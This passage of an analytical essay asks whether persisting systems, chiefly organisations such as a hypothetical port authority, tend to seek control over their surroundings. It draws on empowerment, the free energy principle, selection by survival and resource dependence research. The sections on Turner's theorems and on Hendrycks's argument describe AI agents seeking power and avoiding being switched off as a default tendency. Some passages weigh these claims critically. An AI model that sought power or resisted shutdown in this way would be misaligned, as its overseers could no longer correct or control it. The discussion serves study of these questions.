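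Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, which may be very different from what it does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats the maximisation in the formula as a way to score a situation, not as a model of how a person will behave in it. To predict behaviour from the score, we have to assume that the agent wants a high score, which is what the control hypothesis is supposed to establish.

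*Active Inference* (2026) comes closest to removing that assumption. It studies agents that minimise free energy, a quantity that is low when an agent's observations match its expectations. Seeking expected observations is similar to trying to stay steady. According to the paper, such an agent's empowerment increases as it explores, even though nobody gave it that goal. If this were true of systems in general, it would provide the link that the control hypothesis needs between staying steady and seeking more control.

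However, the paper measures subjective empowerment, which is the control an agent believes it has. An agent can increase its subjective empowerment by learning what a row of switches does, without gaining any switches. The result makes it plausible that staying steady leads to learning, but a port authority can learn how the railway works without owning it.

### The pendulum that stands up

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) tried something more ambitious, which was to derive the same preference for open futures from physics. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, they proposed a force that pushes a system towards states from which more future paths are available. The force depends on the entropy of all the paths the system could follow over a fixed period, which is roughly a measure of how many and how varied they are. It points in the direction in which this entropy increases fastest.

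They tried it in four simulations: a particle in a box, a pole on a moving cart, and two puzzles whose solutions they described as tool use and social cooperation. The pole swung up and balanced on its end, a normally unstable position. Hewitt (2013), reporting on the work, explained that the pole has a greater variety of possible motions from there. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that the software "actually self-determines what its own objective is".

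The obvious objection is that the programmers put the force in by hand. A real pole on a cart falls over, but the simulated one stays up because the software calculates which positions have the most varied futures and pushes the pole towards them. This shows that a preference for open futures can produce clever-looking behaviour, but not that anything in nature has that preference. The simulation also still has an objective, which is written into the rule for calculating the force.

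Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, found a problem in the definition. If a system moves in small steps with some random noise in each, the entropy of its future paths is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, that sum is the same from every starting point. The entropy therefore doesn't increase in any direction, and the force is zero. The walls of the box don't change this, because the particle bounces off them without loss. Kappen thought hidden variables might still produce a force in the two puzzles, but not for the particle or the pole. A different definition, which compares the paths with those of some reference process, could produce a force, but the original paper doesn't specify a reference process.

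*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the principle much more modestly, as a claim about our knowledge. If we have no idea which future path a system will take, we might treat all of them as equally likely. Suppose the system can start with step A, which leads to one path, or step B, which leads to three. We should then expect it to take step B three times in four. This expectation comes from our ignorance rather than from anything pushing the system, and someone who knew more about the system might expect something else.

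Salge and colleagues wondered whether physics could supply a primitive version of empowerment. They thought it might if someone could derive from basic physics the principle that systems far from equilibrium produce entropy as fast as they can. In 2013, they reported that every attempt had failed.

### Three times in four

The same fraction appears in the best-known argument that almost any goal leads to power-seeking. The argument comes from research on artificial intelligence, but its mathematics applies to any decision-maker that fits its assumptions. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues considered an agent in a world with known states and rules, where a reward function assigns a value to each state. They asked which choice would be best under most reward functions.

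If an agent must choose between two paths, and the first leads to one end state while the second leads to three, the second is more likely to lead to the highest reward. This holds when each end state's reward is random and drawn independently from the same distribution, because each is then equally likely to have the highest. An agent that seeks the highest reward will therefore take the second path three times in four.

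The first path leads to only one reward, which is worth 1/2 on average if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of the three rewards down the second path is worth 3/4 on average. Turner and colleagues use this kind of average to define power. Roughly, an agent has more power in a state if it could do better from there, averaged over many goals it might have.

The theorems are more general than the example, and they don't require independent rewards. If the second path leads to everything the first does, or to a copy of it, and to more besides, then for any assignment of rewards, the second path is at least as good under at least half of the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states. The theorems cover many cases in which an agent can be switched off. Being off is a single end state and staying on leads to several, so most reward functions favour staying on. This formally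 connects survival with keeping options open, although it treats survival as a means to other goals and not as the reason for having them.

Firms do not make optimal choices, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that a process that is retargetable enough has the same tendency, whether or not it finds the best outcome. A process is retargetable if changing some setting, such as which outcome earns a reward, changes which outcome it produces. In the example with four end states, an agent that checks them in random order and accepts the first one above some standard will also go down the second path three times in four. So will an agent that looks for the worst end state, because each of the four is equally likely to be the worst.

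This makes the argument apply much more widely, since a port authority is clearly retargetable to some extent. Its owners can tell it to maximise tonnage, profit or local jobs, and it will behave differently. If most of those targets make the railway worth having, we can predict that the authority will buy it without knowing which target it has.

But the perverse agent also shows that the result has little to do with control being good for anyone. The calculation depends on how many end states each path leads to and on treating them alike. If we regard the three states on the second path as minor variations on one outcome that always have the same reward, the fraction falls to a half. A closed port can become a marina, a housing estate, a nature reserve or a ruin. Someone who cared about these differences could count four end states for closure, and someone who cared only about cargo would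 count one. Real targets also aren't random. If a port authority's statute makes the single state on the first path the best one, the number of states on the second doesn't matter.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that a rational agent with random desires tends to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He found no similar bias towards the other items on the standard list of useful means, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. The bias towards later choices supports part of the control hypothesis. The lack of a similar bias towards self-preservation is a difficulty for the hypothesis, in which survival is the reason for seeking control.

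In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not help us predict much. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. Suppose the port authority can afford either the railway or the dredging company that keeps its channel open. The railway gives it more power if it wants inland trade, and the dredging company gives it more if it wants bigger ships. We can't predict which it will buy just from knowing that it seeks power. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for prediction when an agent could get absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

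### What control costs

These calculations leave out the resources an agent needs to keep its options available. Each doubling of the number of outcomes an agent can bring about adds one bit of empowerment, so going from 2 to 4 adds as much as going from 200 to 400. The resources needed to keep those options available may well double each time too. Suppose, as an invented example, that each option takes resources worth a tenth as much as one bit. The benefit minus the value of the resources is then greatest at 14 options, and an agent with 30 would do better to give some up. If the resources needed rise in proportion to the number of options, their value will eventually exceed a benefit that rises with the logarithm of that number.

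Even very simple agents use physical resources to control their surroundings. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures empowerment per joule, which combines control and the energy spent on it in one figure. Salge and colleagues expect evolution to reduce the eyes of fish in permanently dark water, along with the parts of the brain that serve them. For an organisation, the burdens of control are mostly money, attention and blame. Once the port authority owns the railway, for example, it has to inspect the bridges and answer for late trains.

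Control also has competitors as a means of survival:

- Dormancy. A spore waits for better conditions, and a port authority can lay up half its cranes and wait for trade to recover.
- Insulation. The stock on the quay that covered four days' delay did the work of several extra responses.
- Retreat. A system can leave the part of its environment that causes the trouble, as when a port gives up containers and handles only timber.

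Even an agent that maximises only its own empowerment may retreat. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* simulated several agents together and found that interacting with a hard-to-predict agent lowers empowerment, so agents that maximised their own empowerment avoided one another. By the same reasoning, a port authority might leave an erratic planning board alone instead of trying to get a seat on it.

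Whether control is worth seeking depends on where the disruptions come from. If most of a port's delays come from one railway that is cheap to buy, buying it is probably the better choice. If they come from weather, wars and the price of oil, the port can't control them, and a larger reserve will do more good.

### Who does the choosing?

Most of these arguments also assume that someone or something is choosing. Turner's agent compares the paths, and in the physics simulations the software calculates which way to push. Klyubin and colleagues describe their agent as having "free will", meaning that it can perform any sequence of actions whatever its circumstances. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) explicitly assumes that the agent can choose its actions without constraint, because otherwise it may not reach the maximum in the formula.

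Organisations don't have this freedom. Suppose a port authority has two departments, each with two possible actions, and every combination leads to a different outcome. If someone could set both departments freely, there would be four outcomes and 2 bits of empowerment. If a union agreement obliges both to do the same thing, there are two outcomes and 1 bit. The more an organisation's parts constrain each other, the more we overstate its control by applying the formula as if it were a single free agent.

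An electricity grid is a harder case because no one can choose the combination of actions that the formula assumes. Separate companies own the equipment, automatic devices trip within fractions of a second, and millions of customers turn things on without asking anyone. We could still compute a very large number of bits by treating the switches and power stations as actuators and the meters as sensors. Requisite variety does apply to a grid, because it concerns only the relation between disturbances, responses and outcomes. An engineer can use it to show that the grid has too few responses, but not to predict that the grid will acquire more.

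A firm's board can prefer the path with more options, but then the purpose behind the purchase may be one that the directors hold and record in the minutes. The arguments work less well where nobody intends the control, which is where the control hypothesis is most distinctive. To apply them there, we would need a process that favors systems with more control without comparing options. The main candidate is selection, in which systems with less control disappear.

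## Does survival alone favour systems that seek control?

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the usual conditions for natural selection in 1970. The members of a population differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce more than others (differential reproduction), and offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that matter (heredity). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection doesn't depend on DNA or any other feature unique to living things. A population of firms could therefore meet the conditions.

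Port authorities have no offspring, but differential persistence could still favour those with control over their surroundings if they closed less often than the others. This process is weaker than natural selection, and it does not require anyone to compare options or ports to compete with each other.

### Two hundred ports

Suppose a country has 200 ports. A hundred of them make a habit of taking over whatever they depend on, such as railways and dredging companies, and 95 per cent of these survive each year. The other hundred never take over anything, and 90 per cent of them survive each year. No port changes its habits and no new ports open. After twenty years, the numbers left are:

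Acquisitive ports: 100 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36

Other ports: 100 × 0.90²⁰ ≈ 12

The acquisitive share of all ports has risen from half to three-quarters. After another twenty years, there would be about 13 acquisitive ports and one or two others.

The average surviving port was more acquisitive by the twentieth year, although no individual port had become more so. Every acquisitive port had been acquisitive from the start, and far fewer of them remained. Someone who surveyed the coast that year might wrongly conclude that ports tend to become acquisitive.

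The result also depends on what replaces the ports that close. If equal numbers of both kinds open each year, the acquisitive share settles at two-thirds, because acquisitive ports last twenty years on average and the others last ten. The share keeps rising only if there is something like heredity. If the founders of new ports copied the ports around them, more and more of the new ports would be acquisitive, and eventually nearly all ports would be.

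The calculation assumes that control keeps ports open. Perhaps rich ports can both afford railways and survive slumps, and the railways make no difference. The survival rates could then be exactly the same, even though borrowing to buy a railway would not help a poor port survive. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to compare acquisitive and unacquisitive ports that were equally rich.

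### Why this port?

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes explaining what a population is like from explaining what one of its members is like. Differential persistence explains why three-quarters of the surviving ports are acquisitive, but not why any particular port is. Each acquisitive survivor was already acquisitive before the other ports closed, and would have been just as acquisitive if they had all stayed open. It might have become so because of a director's bonus, or a bad winter when the trains stopped.

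Sober made the same argument about organisms, where it is more controversial. Birch (2012) reconstructs it in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* with a family of organisms that each have one parent. Selection favours trait G over trait B, which explains why a parent with G has two offspring while another organism has none. But selection doesn't explain why one of those offspring has G instead of B. Under different selection, that offspring would either have had G anyway or never have existed. Sober compared this to his sweet tooth, which explains why he orders dessert but not why he gets cake instead of ice cream.

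Birch accepts Sober's claim about what would have happened but rejects the test Sober bases on it. Suppose leaves on the line in London and a strike in Paris each prevent a train journey to Paris. Removing either alone would not have got the traveller there, so each would fail Sober's test, yet both help to explain why the traveller is still in London. Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. We construct the most plausible story in which the other outcome happens, then look for the events we had to change.

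This procedure mostly supports Sober when applied to the ports. A port that took over nothing had a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. If one of the surviving ports that bought a railway were open today without it, the most plausible explanation would be that the port never bought the railway and was lucky. If a port that took over nothing had almost no chance of lasting, the explanation would also have to include a gentler environment. The harshness of the real environment would then help to explain why a port that is still open has a railway.

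Karen Neander, another philosopher, replied to Sober that selection can explain more when it is cumulative. Suppose a population has 1,000 births in each generation, and trait B appears by chance in one birth in a thousand but is useful only in organisms that already have trait A. While only one organism has A, the two traits are very unlikely to occur together. Once selection has spread A to the whole population, about one birth in each generation will combine them. Selection for A therefore helps explain how an organism with both traits came to exist.

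Ports that merely persist do not multiply. The number of acquisitive ports falls from 100 to 36, so there are fewer places where a second improvement could occur. But each acquisitive port lasts twice as long on average, which gives it twice as long to make a second improvement. For example, a port that has bought its railway might learn to draft its own safety rules. Some improvements can therefore accumulate without reproduction, but twice as many chances is a small gain compared with the thousandfold increase in Neander's kind of case.

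### Selection without offspring

Biologists have had a similar argument about the whole Earth. In a 1981 essay, W. Ford Doolittle criticised James Lovelock's book about Gaia, which seemed to credit natural selection with the planet's self-regulation. He liked the book's description of life on Earth but thought it was badly wrong about evolution. Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, summarise the standard objection that the Earth doesn't belong to a population of Earths and doesn't reproduce. The Daisyworld model showed that regulation is possible without foresight, but not how it could evolve on a single planet. Meynell and Lopez think the standard objection is misdirected, because they believe the Earth can be an organism without being the kind of individual that evolves by natural selection.

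Doolittle later changed his mind and came to think that survival alone can be a kind of selection, since a biosphere that has lasted longer has had more time to acquire features that help it last. These features can arise for reasons unrelated to the biosphere's survival. Viruses carry genes between microbes, for example, because viruses that do so spread. This gene transfer also helps microbes adapt when conditions change, which keeps the planet's nutrient cycles going. In his book *Darwinizing Gaia* (2024), Doolittle calls for biologists to reconsider their early rejection of evolutionary explanations of Gaia.

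Other philosophers of biology have been sceptical of selection without reproduction. Samir Okasha noted that atoms also decay and buildings also come down at different rates, and thought such selection would not produce adaptations. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that if nothing multiplies, some members can do better than others only if the population shrinks. Doolittle allowed that lower-level selection may be needed to explain where useful features come from. In a port authority, the lower level is its staff, who introduce new practices for their own reasons. Differential persistence could explain why a practice has lasted, but the staff's reasons would still be needed to explain why it began.

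Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, distinguish two kinds of selection based on persistence. In selection by survival, some systems outlast others, as with the 200 ports. In sequential selection, a single system passes through different states, some of which last longer than others. They suggest the second may apply more directly to Gaia, because there is only one Earth.

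*Survival of the Systems* (Lenton, Kohler and colleagues, 2021), a review of how ecosystems and societies might evolve without reproducing, describes Ashby's homeostat as an example of sequential selection. The homeostat's weakness is that random rewiring destroys whatever it had built up before. Living systems and societies can change more gradually and keep information in genes or written records. In the northern Pueblo region of the south-western United States, people made at least four attempts at a stable political order. Each ended in violence and a fall in inequality, but a high proportion of the people and their culture survived. A relatively stable order appeared around AD 1300 and lasted until the Spanish invaded two centuries later.

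This fits sequential selection, but people who had lived through a failed order, or heard about it from their grandparents, could also have avoided its mistakes deliberately. The record of four failures and a success is consistent with both explanations.

The same review has better examples of systems that alter their surroundings. *Sphagnum* mosses make the soil acidic and waterlogged, which keeps out the trees that would otherwise replace the bog. Grasslands promote fire and grazing, which kill young trees. They have spread to a third of the Earth's productive land in about 35 million years. Lenton and colleagues think flammability is hard to explain as an adaptation of individual plants, so they regard it as a property of the whole system. If we count only the grass as the system, its effect on its surroundings is fairly close to what the control hypothesis predicts, without any intent.

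Survival can favour systems that control their environment, but it can also favour systems that need less from it. The Amazon rainforest grows on very poor soil and lasts by recycling its own nutrients, which makes it less dependent on outside supplies.

Lenton and colleagues also say that sequential selection is too slow to explain rapid recent cultural change, probably because it can't combine useful innovations that arise in different systems. They propose testing persistence-based selection with microbes. Researchers would assemble communities that recycle nutrients and others that don't, see which last longer in isolation, and then let them mix. A similar experiment could test the control hypothesis more directly by comparing communities that alter their surroundings with communities that tolerate them.

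### The free energy principle

The most general argument from persistence is the free energy principle, which is due mainly to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It tries to show that anything that lasts will look as if it regulates its exchanges with the world. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A thing that lasts spends most of its time in a limited range of states. A living person's temperature, for instance, is nearly always close to 37 °C. We can measure how unusual a state is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. A state that the thing is in half the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that it is in 1/1,024 of the time has a surprisal of 10 bits.
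2. Random disturbances keep pushing the thing into unusual states. If it nevertheless remains in its usual range over the long run, its own dynamics must tend to bring it back, which means that they tend to reduce surprisal.
3. The thing has a boundary called a Markov blanket. Given the state of the boundary, the inside provides no further information about the outside, and vice versa. Part of the boundary carries influences inwards, like the senses, and part carries them outwards, like the muscles.
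4. The inside and outside are connected only through this boundary, so we can interpret the inside as an estimate of what is outside. Free energy is an upper limit on surprisal that depends on this estimate. The thing then looks as if it is improving its estimate, and acting on the world, so as to keep its free energy low.

*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) applies this argument to any "thing" that reaches a steady state while energy or matter flows through it. If the argument works, the things that remain will appear to regulate their surroundings, because the others have not lasted.

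Critics have disputed both the proof and its scope. Biehl and colleagues' *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) challenges the derivation of the claim that such systems necessarily appear to make inferences. Their objections don't affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy, but the control hypothesis relies on the derivation to show that persistence leads to regulation. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* suggests that the critique may apply to early versions of the argument rather than to the principle itself.

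*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) sets out the principle's assumptions. Among other things, the system's next step must depend on its present state, not its history. The system and its surroundings together must have a steady state, in which the long-run probability of each condition does not change. The boundary must also separate the inside from the outside, but X-rays and gravity act on neurons without passing through the senses.

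The steady-state assumption fits the control hypothesis especially poorly, because a port authority that kept extending its reach for twenty years was not in a steady state. The principle applies much better to a port authority that keeps topping up its cash reserve.

Markov blankets began as a statistical tool for working out which variables in a model we can ignore. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues argue that writers on free energy often treat them as physical boundaries, like a cell membrane, without showing that the boundary in the model also exists in the world. An analyst could draw one blanket around the port authority and another around the authority and its railway, and the mathematics wouldn't show which of them was the real organisation.

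*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports similar complaints that many interesting systems appear to have many blankets, while others exchange matter with their surroundings or are too closely coupled to them to have a clear blanket. The paper argues that many of these problems come from treating blankets as fixed, and offers a method for identifying objects whose boundaries move. This would help describe a port authority that keeps absorbing its neighbours, although measuring its control would still require a fixed boundary.

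*One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends the principle by claiming that, as the number of dimensions grows, essentially all systems have Markov blankets in a weakened sense that allows the blanket to leak. Even if this is true, it gives the control hypothesis little support, because having a blanket wouldn't distinguish a firm that takes over its suppliers from one that leaves them alone.

Beni and Friston (2024), who support the principle, use *Carving teleology at its joints* to separate systems that only minimise free energy in the present from systems that can also model what would happen if they acted differently. Only the second kind has goals in the fuller sense. They write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot", although they describe both people and the weather as minimising free energy. A port authority's planning department compares possible futures, but the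 people in it do so knowingly. The part of the principle that covers systems without intent also covers the weather, so being covered by it does not show that a system seeks control of its surroundings.

### How often organisations die

Selection has little effect unless organisations die fairly often. Michael Hannan and John Freeman founded organisational ecology, the study of how populations of organisations change as some form and others fail. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they argued that selection favours organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they have done. This requires stable routines, which make an organisation hard to change, so selection tends to favour inertia. They also expected that reorganising an organisation's core would temporarily raise its risk of dying, even if the change would help it later.

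This is a problem for the idea that survivors will seek control. A port authority that buys a railway has to learn a new business, and may fail while learning it. But if the railway was its least reliable supplier, owning it might make the port more reliable. Hannan and Freeman's theory allows for both outcomes, but it does suggest that many old organisations have survived by carrying on as before, which can look like determination from outside.

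The two best-known counts of how many government agencies cease to exist give different results. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman traced 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), found that 62 per cent of the agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997.

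The results differ partly because many of Kaufman's agencies had already survived their early years, whereas Lewis followed agencies from their creation. Any count of agency survival also depends on whether renamed or merged agencies are treated as having died.

The difference matters a lot for selection. Kaufman's figures imply that about 0.3 per cent of agencies died each year. Lewis's imply about 4.6 per cent, if we assume that agencies started evenly over the period and faced the same risk every year. Suppose half of agencies are acquisitive at the start, and these face half the risk of dying that the others do. If the others die at Lewis's rate, acquisitive agencies would make up three-quarters of the survivors after about 46 years. At Kaufman's rate, this would take about 650 years, longer than the United States has existed. If Kaufman's rate is closer to the truth for established agencies,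 selection can't explain much about them, and we need to look at what the people inside them do.

### Dogs and airlines

Market competition is probably a better candidate for selection than government. Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would act as natural selection on AI systems and make them selfish and power-seeking. In their response, Boudry and Friederich agree that many markets meet Lewontin's conditions, since products differ, new ones descend from old ones, and consumers keep some lines going and let others die out.

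Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, offspring inherit their traits only from their parents, and small random changes accumulate gradually. Firms, by contrast, copy ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a product from scratch. Most importantly, people with foresight do much of the selecting. Boudry and Friederich compare this to dog breeding. Many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders wanted them to be, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone. Dogs still vary, inherit their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so they meet the conditions for natural selection, but here selection favours submissiveness. Breeders can also select for aggression if they want fighting dogs.

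Boudry and Friederich's main commercial example is aviation. Passengers and regulators care about safety, so competition has helped make flying safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that a long struggle for survival without human supervision would favour dominance and self-preservation, but they deny that an ordinary competitive market is such a struggle.

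This is a good argument about products, but the control hypothesis is about organisations. Passengers who choose the safest airline are selecting for safety, and most of them don't know or care whether it owns its fuel supplier. An airline that satisfied all of them could also last longer because it controlled its fuel. To find out whether the market favours control, we would need to compare the lifespans of similar airlines that do and don't own their fuel supplier.

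The breeding comparison does apply directly to organisations that somebody else can close. Suppose the state dislikes ports that encroach on its other agencies, and closes enough of them to swap the survival rates in the earlier example, so that 90 per cent of the acquisitive ports and 95 per cent of the others survive each year. After twenty years, three-quarters of the ports still open would never have taken over anything.

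## Do organisations try to control their surroundings?

Organisation researchers have the most developed evidence on the pattern claim, because they can count what organisations do. For about fifty years they have recorded which firms buy, form alliances with or share directors with their suppliers, and have compared this with how much the firms depend on one another. The port authority that bought its railway would be one case in such a study.

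### Protecting the core

*Organizations in Action* (1967), by the sociologist James D. Thompson, starts from the premise that an organisation works most efficiently when nothing unexpected happens, but has to deal with an unpredictable outside world. Thompson expected organisations to respond by protecting their core technology, the work they exist to do. A port's core technology, for example, is moving containers between ships and the quay.

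*The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists Thompson's ways of doing this. A port authority could store spare crane parts and diesel (buffering), charge less for ships that arrive midweek (smoothing), and forecast the Christmas rush and hire extra crews. If there were still too many ships, it would have to ration its quays by deciding which to unload first.

Of these, only the midweek discount is meant to change anything outside the port, and shipping lines can ignore it. Later in the book, Thompson also expected organisations to take over activities that would otherwise be a serious source of uncertainty, which could well include the railway. But he treated this as another way to protect the core, so under his theory a port served by a reliable railway has no reason to buy it.

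Thompson's propositions begin with the words "Under norms of rationality", so they describe what organisations do if the people in them have to act sensibly. Kamps (1999) put Thompson's argument into formal logic and checked it with a theorem-proving program. Such a proof can show that the conclusions follow from the premises, but not that real organisations behave that way. Protection can also go too far. Lynn, who reviewed later work on buffering, points out that organisations are generally more innovative and responsive when they are exposed to the market. A port authority that shielded its crane crews from every complaint might run smoothly for a while but lose its customers.

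### Depending on a railway

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) centres on dependence. It begins with the control that outsiders have over an organisation because they supply things it needs. An organisation depends more on a supplier if the resource is important, if the supplier can decide who gets it, and if there are few alternatives. Even an inexpensive resource can be important. Electricity may be a small part of a port's budget, but the cranes stop without it.

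A dependent organisation has to satisfy its supplier's demands, so its managers try to reduce the dependence or make it safer. This is resource dependence theory. It describes four main responses:

- Merger. The port authority buys the railway, and can then set the timetable itself.
- Alliance or joint venture. The two agree to share a depot or a booking system, which gives both of them a reason to keep the trains running.
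- Board appointment. The port authority invites the railway's finance director onto its board. She hears about the port's problems early and takes on some responsibility for solving them.
- Political activity. Some dependence is on the law or the public purse, which no one can buy in the ordinary way, so the port authority lobbies for a rail subsidy or a change in the rules.

Each response may create new dependence. Once the port authority owns the railway, it relies on track engineers and on the bank that lent it the money. It may then try to secure those too. An organisation could therefore make a long series of acquisitions to solve separate problems, each partly caused by the last solution, without anybody wanting control in general. This is one way to get the positive feedback that a simple regulator such as a cistern lacks.

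### How strong is the evidence?

In *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, Drees and Heugens (2013) pooled 157 tests of the theory and concluded that its main predictions hold. Their accepted manuscript gives detailed results from 147 studies. They combined the correlations from these studies in a single model that also accounted for each organisation's age, size and earlier ties.

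| Arrangement | Effect of dependence on forming it | Effect of forming it on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directors | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Alliance | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Joint venture | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| In-sourcing (making something instead of buying it) | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Merger or acquisition | 0.09 | 0.00 |

These are standardised coefficients, so the 0.09 for mergers means that organisations one standard deviation more dependent than others scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on merging. The effects of joint ventures and mergers on autonomy were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

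Dependence predicts all five arrangements, but only weakly. Before the adjustments, its average correlation with them ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, so it accounted for about 0.6 to 3 per cent of the variation. Drees and Heugens call these effects small and note that other leading theories of organisations do about equally well. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the as-if claim requires stronger predictions. Someone who knew only how much a port authority depended on its railway would have little idea whether the authority would buy the railway.

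The results for autonomy are a bigger problem for the control hypothesis. Buying another organisation is the most obvious way to control part of the environment, but on average it didn't make the buyer more autonomous. Drees and Heugens suggest this is because a buyer ties up its money and can't easily leave, whereas an organisation in an alliance can let the alliance lapse. They define autonomy as an organisation's freedom to use its own resources without regard to the demands of potential partners, which is different from control over the environment.

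The result that looks most like goal-seeking comes from American studies after 1992, when the United States adopted stricter guidelines on mergers. In these studies, dependence was more strongly associated with shared directors, alliances and joint ventures. This looks like what Nagel called plasticity, since organisations found another route when one became harder. However, Drees and Heugens write that organisations "flee" from mergers, but their manuscript reports no fall in the use of mergers as a response to dependence. It is also hard to separate the effect of the guidelines from that of other changes in American business after 1992.

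None of these correlations shows what the organisations were trying to do. Drees and Heugens say the theory assumes that organisations deliberately try to avoid losing autonomy. They also mention chief executives' hubris and desire for personal gain as another explanation for many mergers.

### Wanting to buy and being able to

Researchers have cited resource dependence theory more readily than they have tested it. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, called it "more of an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable empirical research". Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, analysed how management researchers had used the theory and found some support for that complaint.

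Casciaro and Piskorski thought part of the problem was that the theory combined two kinds of dependence, mutual dependence and power imbalance. Wu et al. define mutual dependence as the sum or average of how much each side depends on the other, and power imbalance as the ratio of the stronger side's power to the weaker side's. Each side's power comes from the other's dependence on it.

Suppose we score dependence out of 10. The port authority's dependence on the railway is 8, and the railway earns most of its money from the port, so its dependence is also 8. Mutual dependence, the sum of the two scores, is 16. The imbalance, the ratio of the higher score to the lower, is 1, so neither side has more power. Now suppose the railway mostly carries coal from inland mines, and its dependence on the port is only 2. Mutual dependence falls to 10, and the imbalance rises to 4 in the railway's favour.

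The port authority has a good reason to buy the railway in both cases, and perhaps a better one in the second, when the railway can charge it almost anything. But in the second case the railway's owners profit from the port's weakness, so they have little reason to sell, and the port authority has no way to pressure them. As Gulati and Sytch (2007) explain the argument, both kinds of dependence create a motive to absorb the partner, but mutual dependence also makes the weaker firm better able to overcome the stronger one's resistance.

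Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. They found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely. A system may therefore lack control where it would gain most from having it. Testing the control hypothesis by counting completed mergers would leave out failed attempts and give too much weight to deals that both sides wanted.

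An older study, *Merger Strategies as a Response to Bilateral Market Power*, examined 1,976 mergers in 11 manufacturing industries. It found that weaker firms were more likely to integrate vertically, by buying a supplier or customer, or to expand, while more powerful firms were likely to find it cheaper to get what they wanted through the market. These results may be compatible with Casciaro and Piskorski's, despite the apparent conflict, because the older study compared types of merger among those that took place, whereas Casciaro and Piskorski examined whether mergers took place at all. A weak firm might rarely manage a merger but still choose a supplier when it does. The finding about powerful firms also makes ownership a questionable measure of control. A port authority that can dictate terms to three railways, for example, does not need to buy any of them.

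Drees and Heugens found that both kinds of dependence had the same average correlation, 0.10, with forming arrangements. However, these averages cover alliances and shared directors as well as mergers, so imbalance may still be an obstacle to mergers in particular. For example, a railway's owners might refuse to sell to the port authority but let one of their directors join its board.

An organisation that always sought more power over its partners would sometimes make itself poorer. In *When more power makes you worse off* (2006), Piskorski and Casciaro argued that when two sides depend heavily on each other, resentment about unfair terms makes them trade less. In a hypothetical case, two equal partners share a surplus of 100 and get 50 each. If one becomes strong enough to take 70 per cent, but reduced trade shrinks the surplus to 60, it gets only 42. Piskorski and Casciaro reported that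 profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported their prediction.

### A charity that outlived polio

Survival and control also do not always go together over the life of a single organisation. Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and by the mid-1950s a vaccine was about to make most of its work unnecessary. The sociologist David Sills studied its local branches in *The Volunteers* (1957). A review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, also titled *The Volunteers*, praised as remarkable his discussion of what happens to an organisation that has fulfilled its function.

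The people who kept the foundation going left good records, so we don't have to describe it as an organisation that refused to die. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how its president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself in 1951 to the head of General Motors just before his car became obsolete. Jonas Salk was only starting work on the vaccine at the time. O'Connor asked Melvin Glasser, a child-welfare activist, to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future.

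Glasser had the Gallup organisation survey 2,000 members of the public, and researchers at Columbia University interview 234 leaders of local chapters. He then drew up 28 criteria for choosing a new mission. Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, traces Sills's book, the classic study of how the foundation might survive its own success, to this research, which the foundation had commissioned as its leaders planned for its survival.

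They were open about those plans. According to an oral history at Columbia University, O'Connor said on the day he announced the vaccine's success that the foundation might turn to mental health. It chose arthritis and birth defects instead, and he launched the new programme at a televised press conference in 1958.

Donations to the foundation, now called the March of Dimes, had peaked at over $64 million in 1954. They fell for ten years and didn't return to that level until the 1980s. By 1959, chapters in half the states were insolvent. The foundation had agreed to merge with the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation, but that organisation's chapters voted against it. In 1964, O'Connor gave up the arthritis programme so that a single new body could run the field. Donations began to recover the next year, after the foundation had narrowed its work to birth defects.

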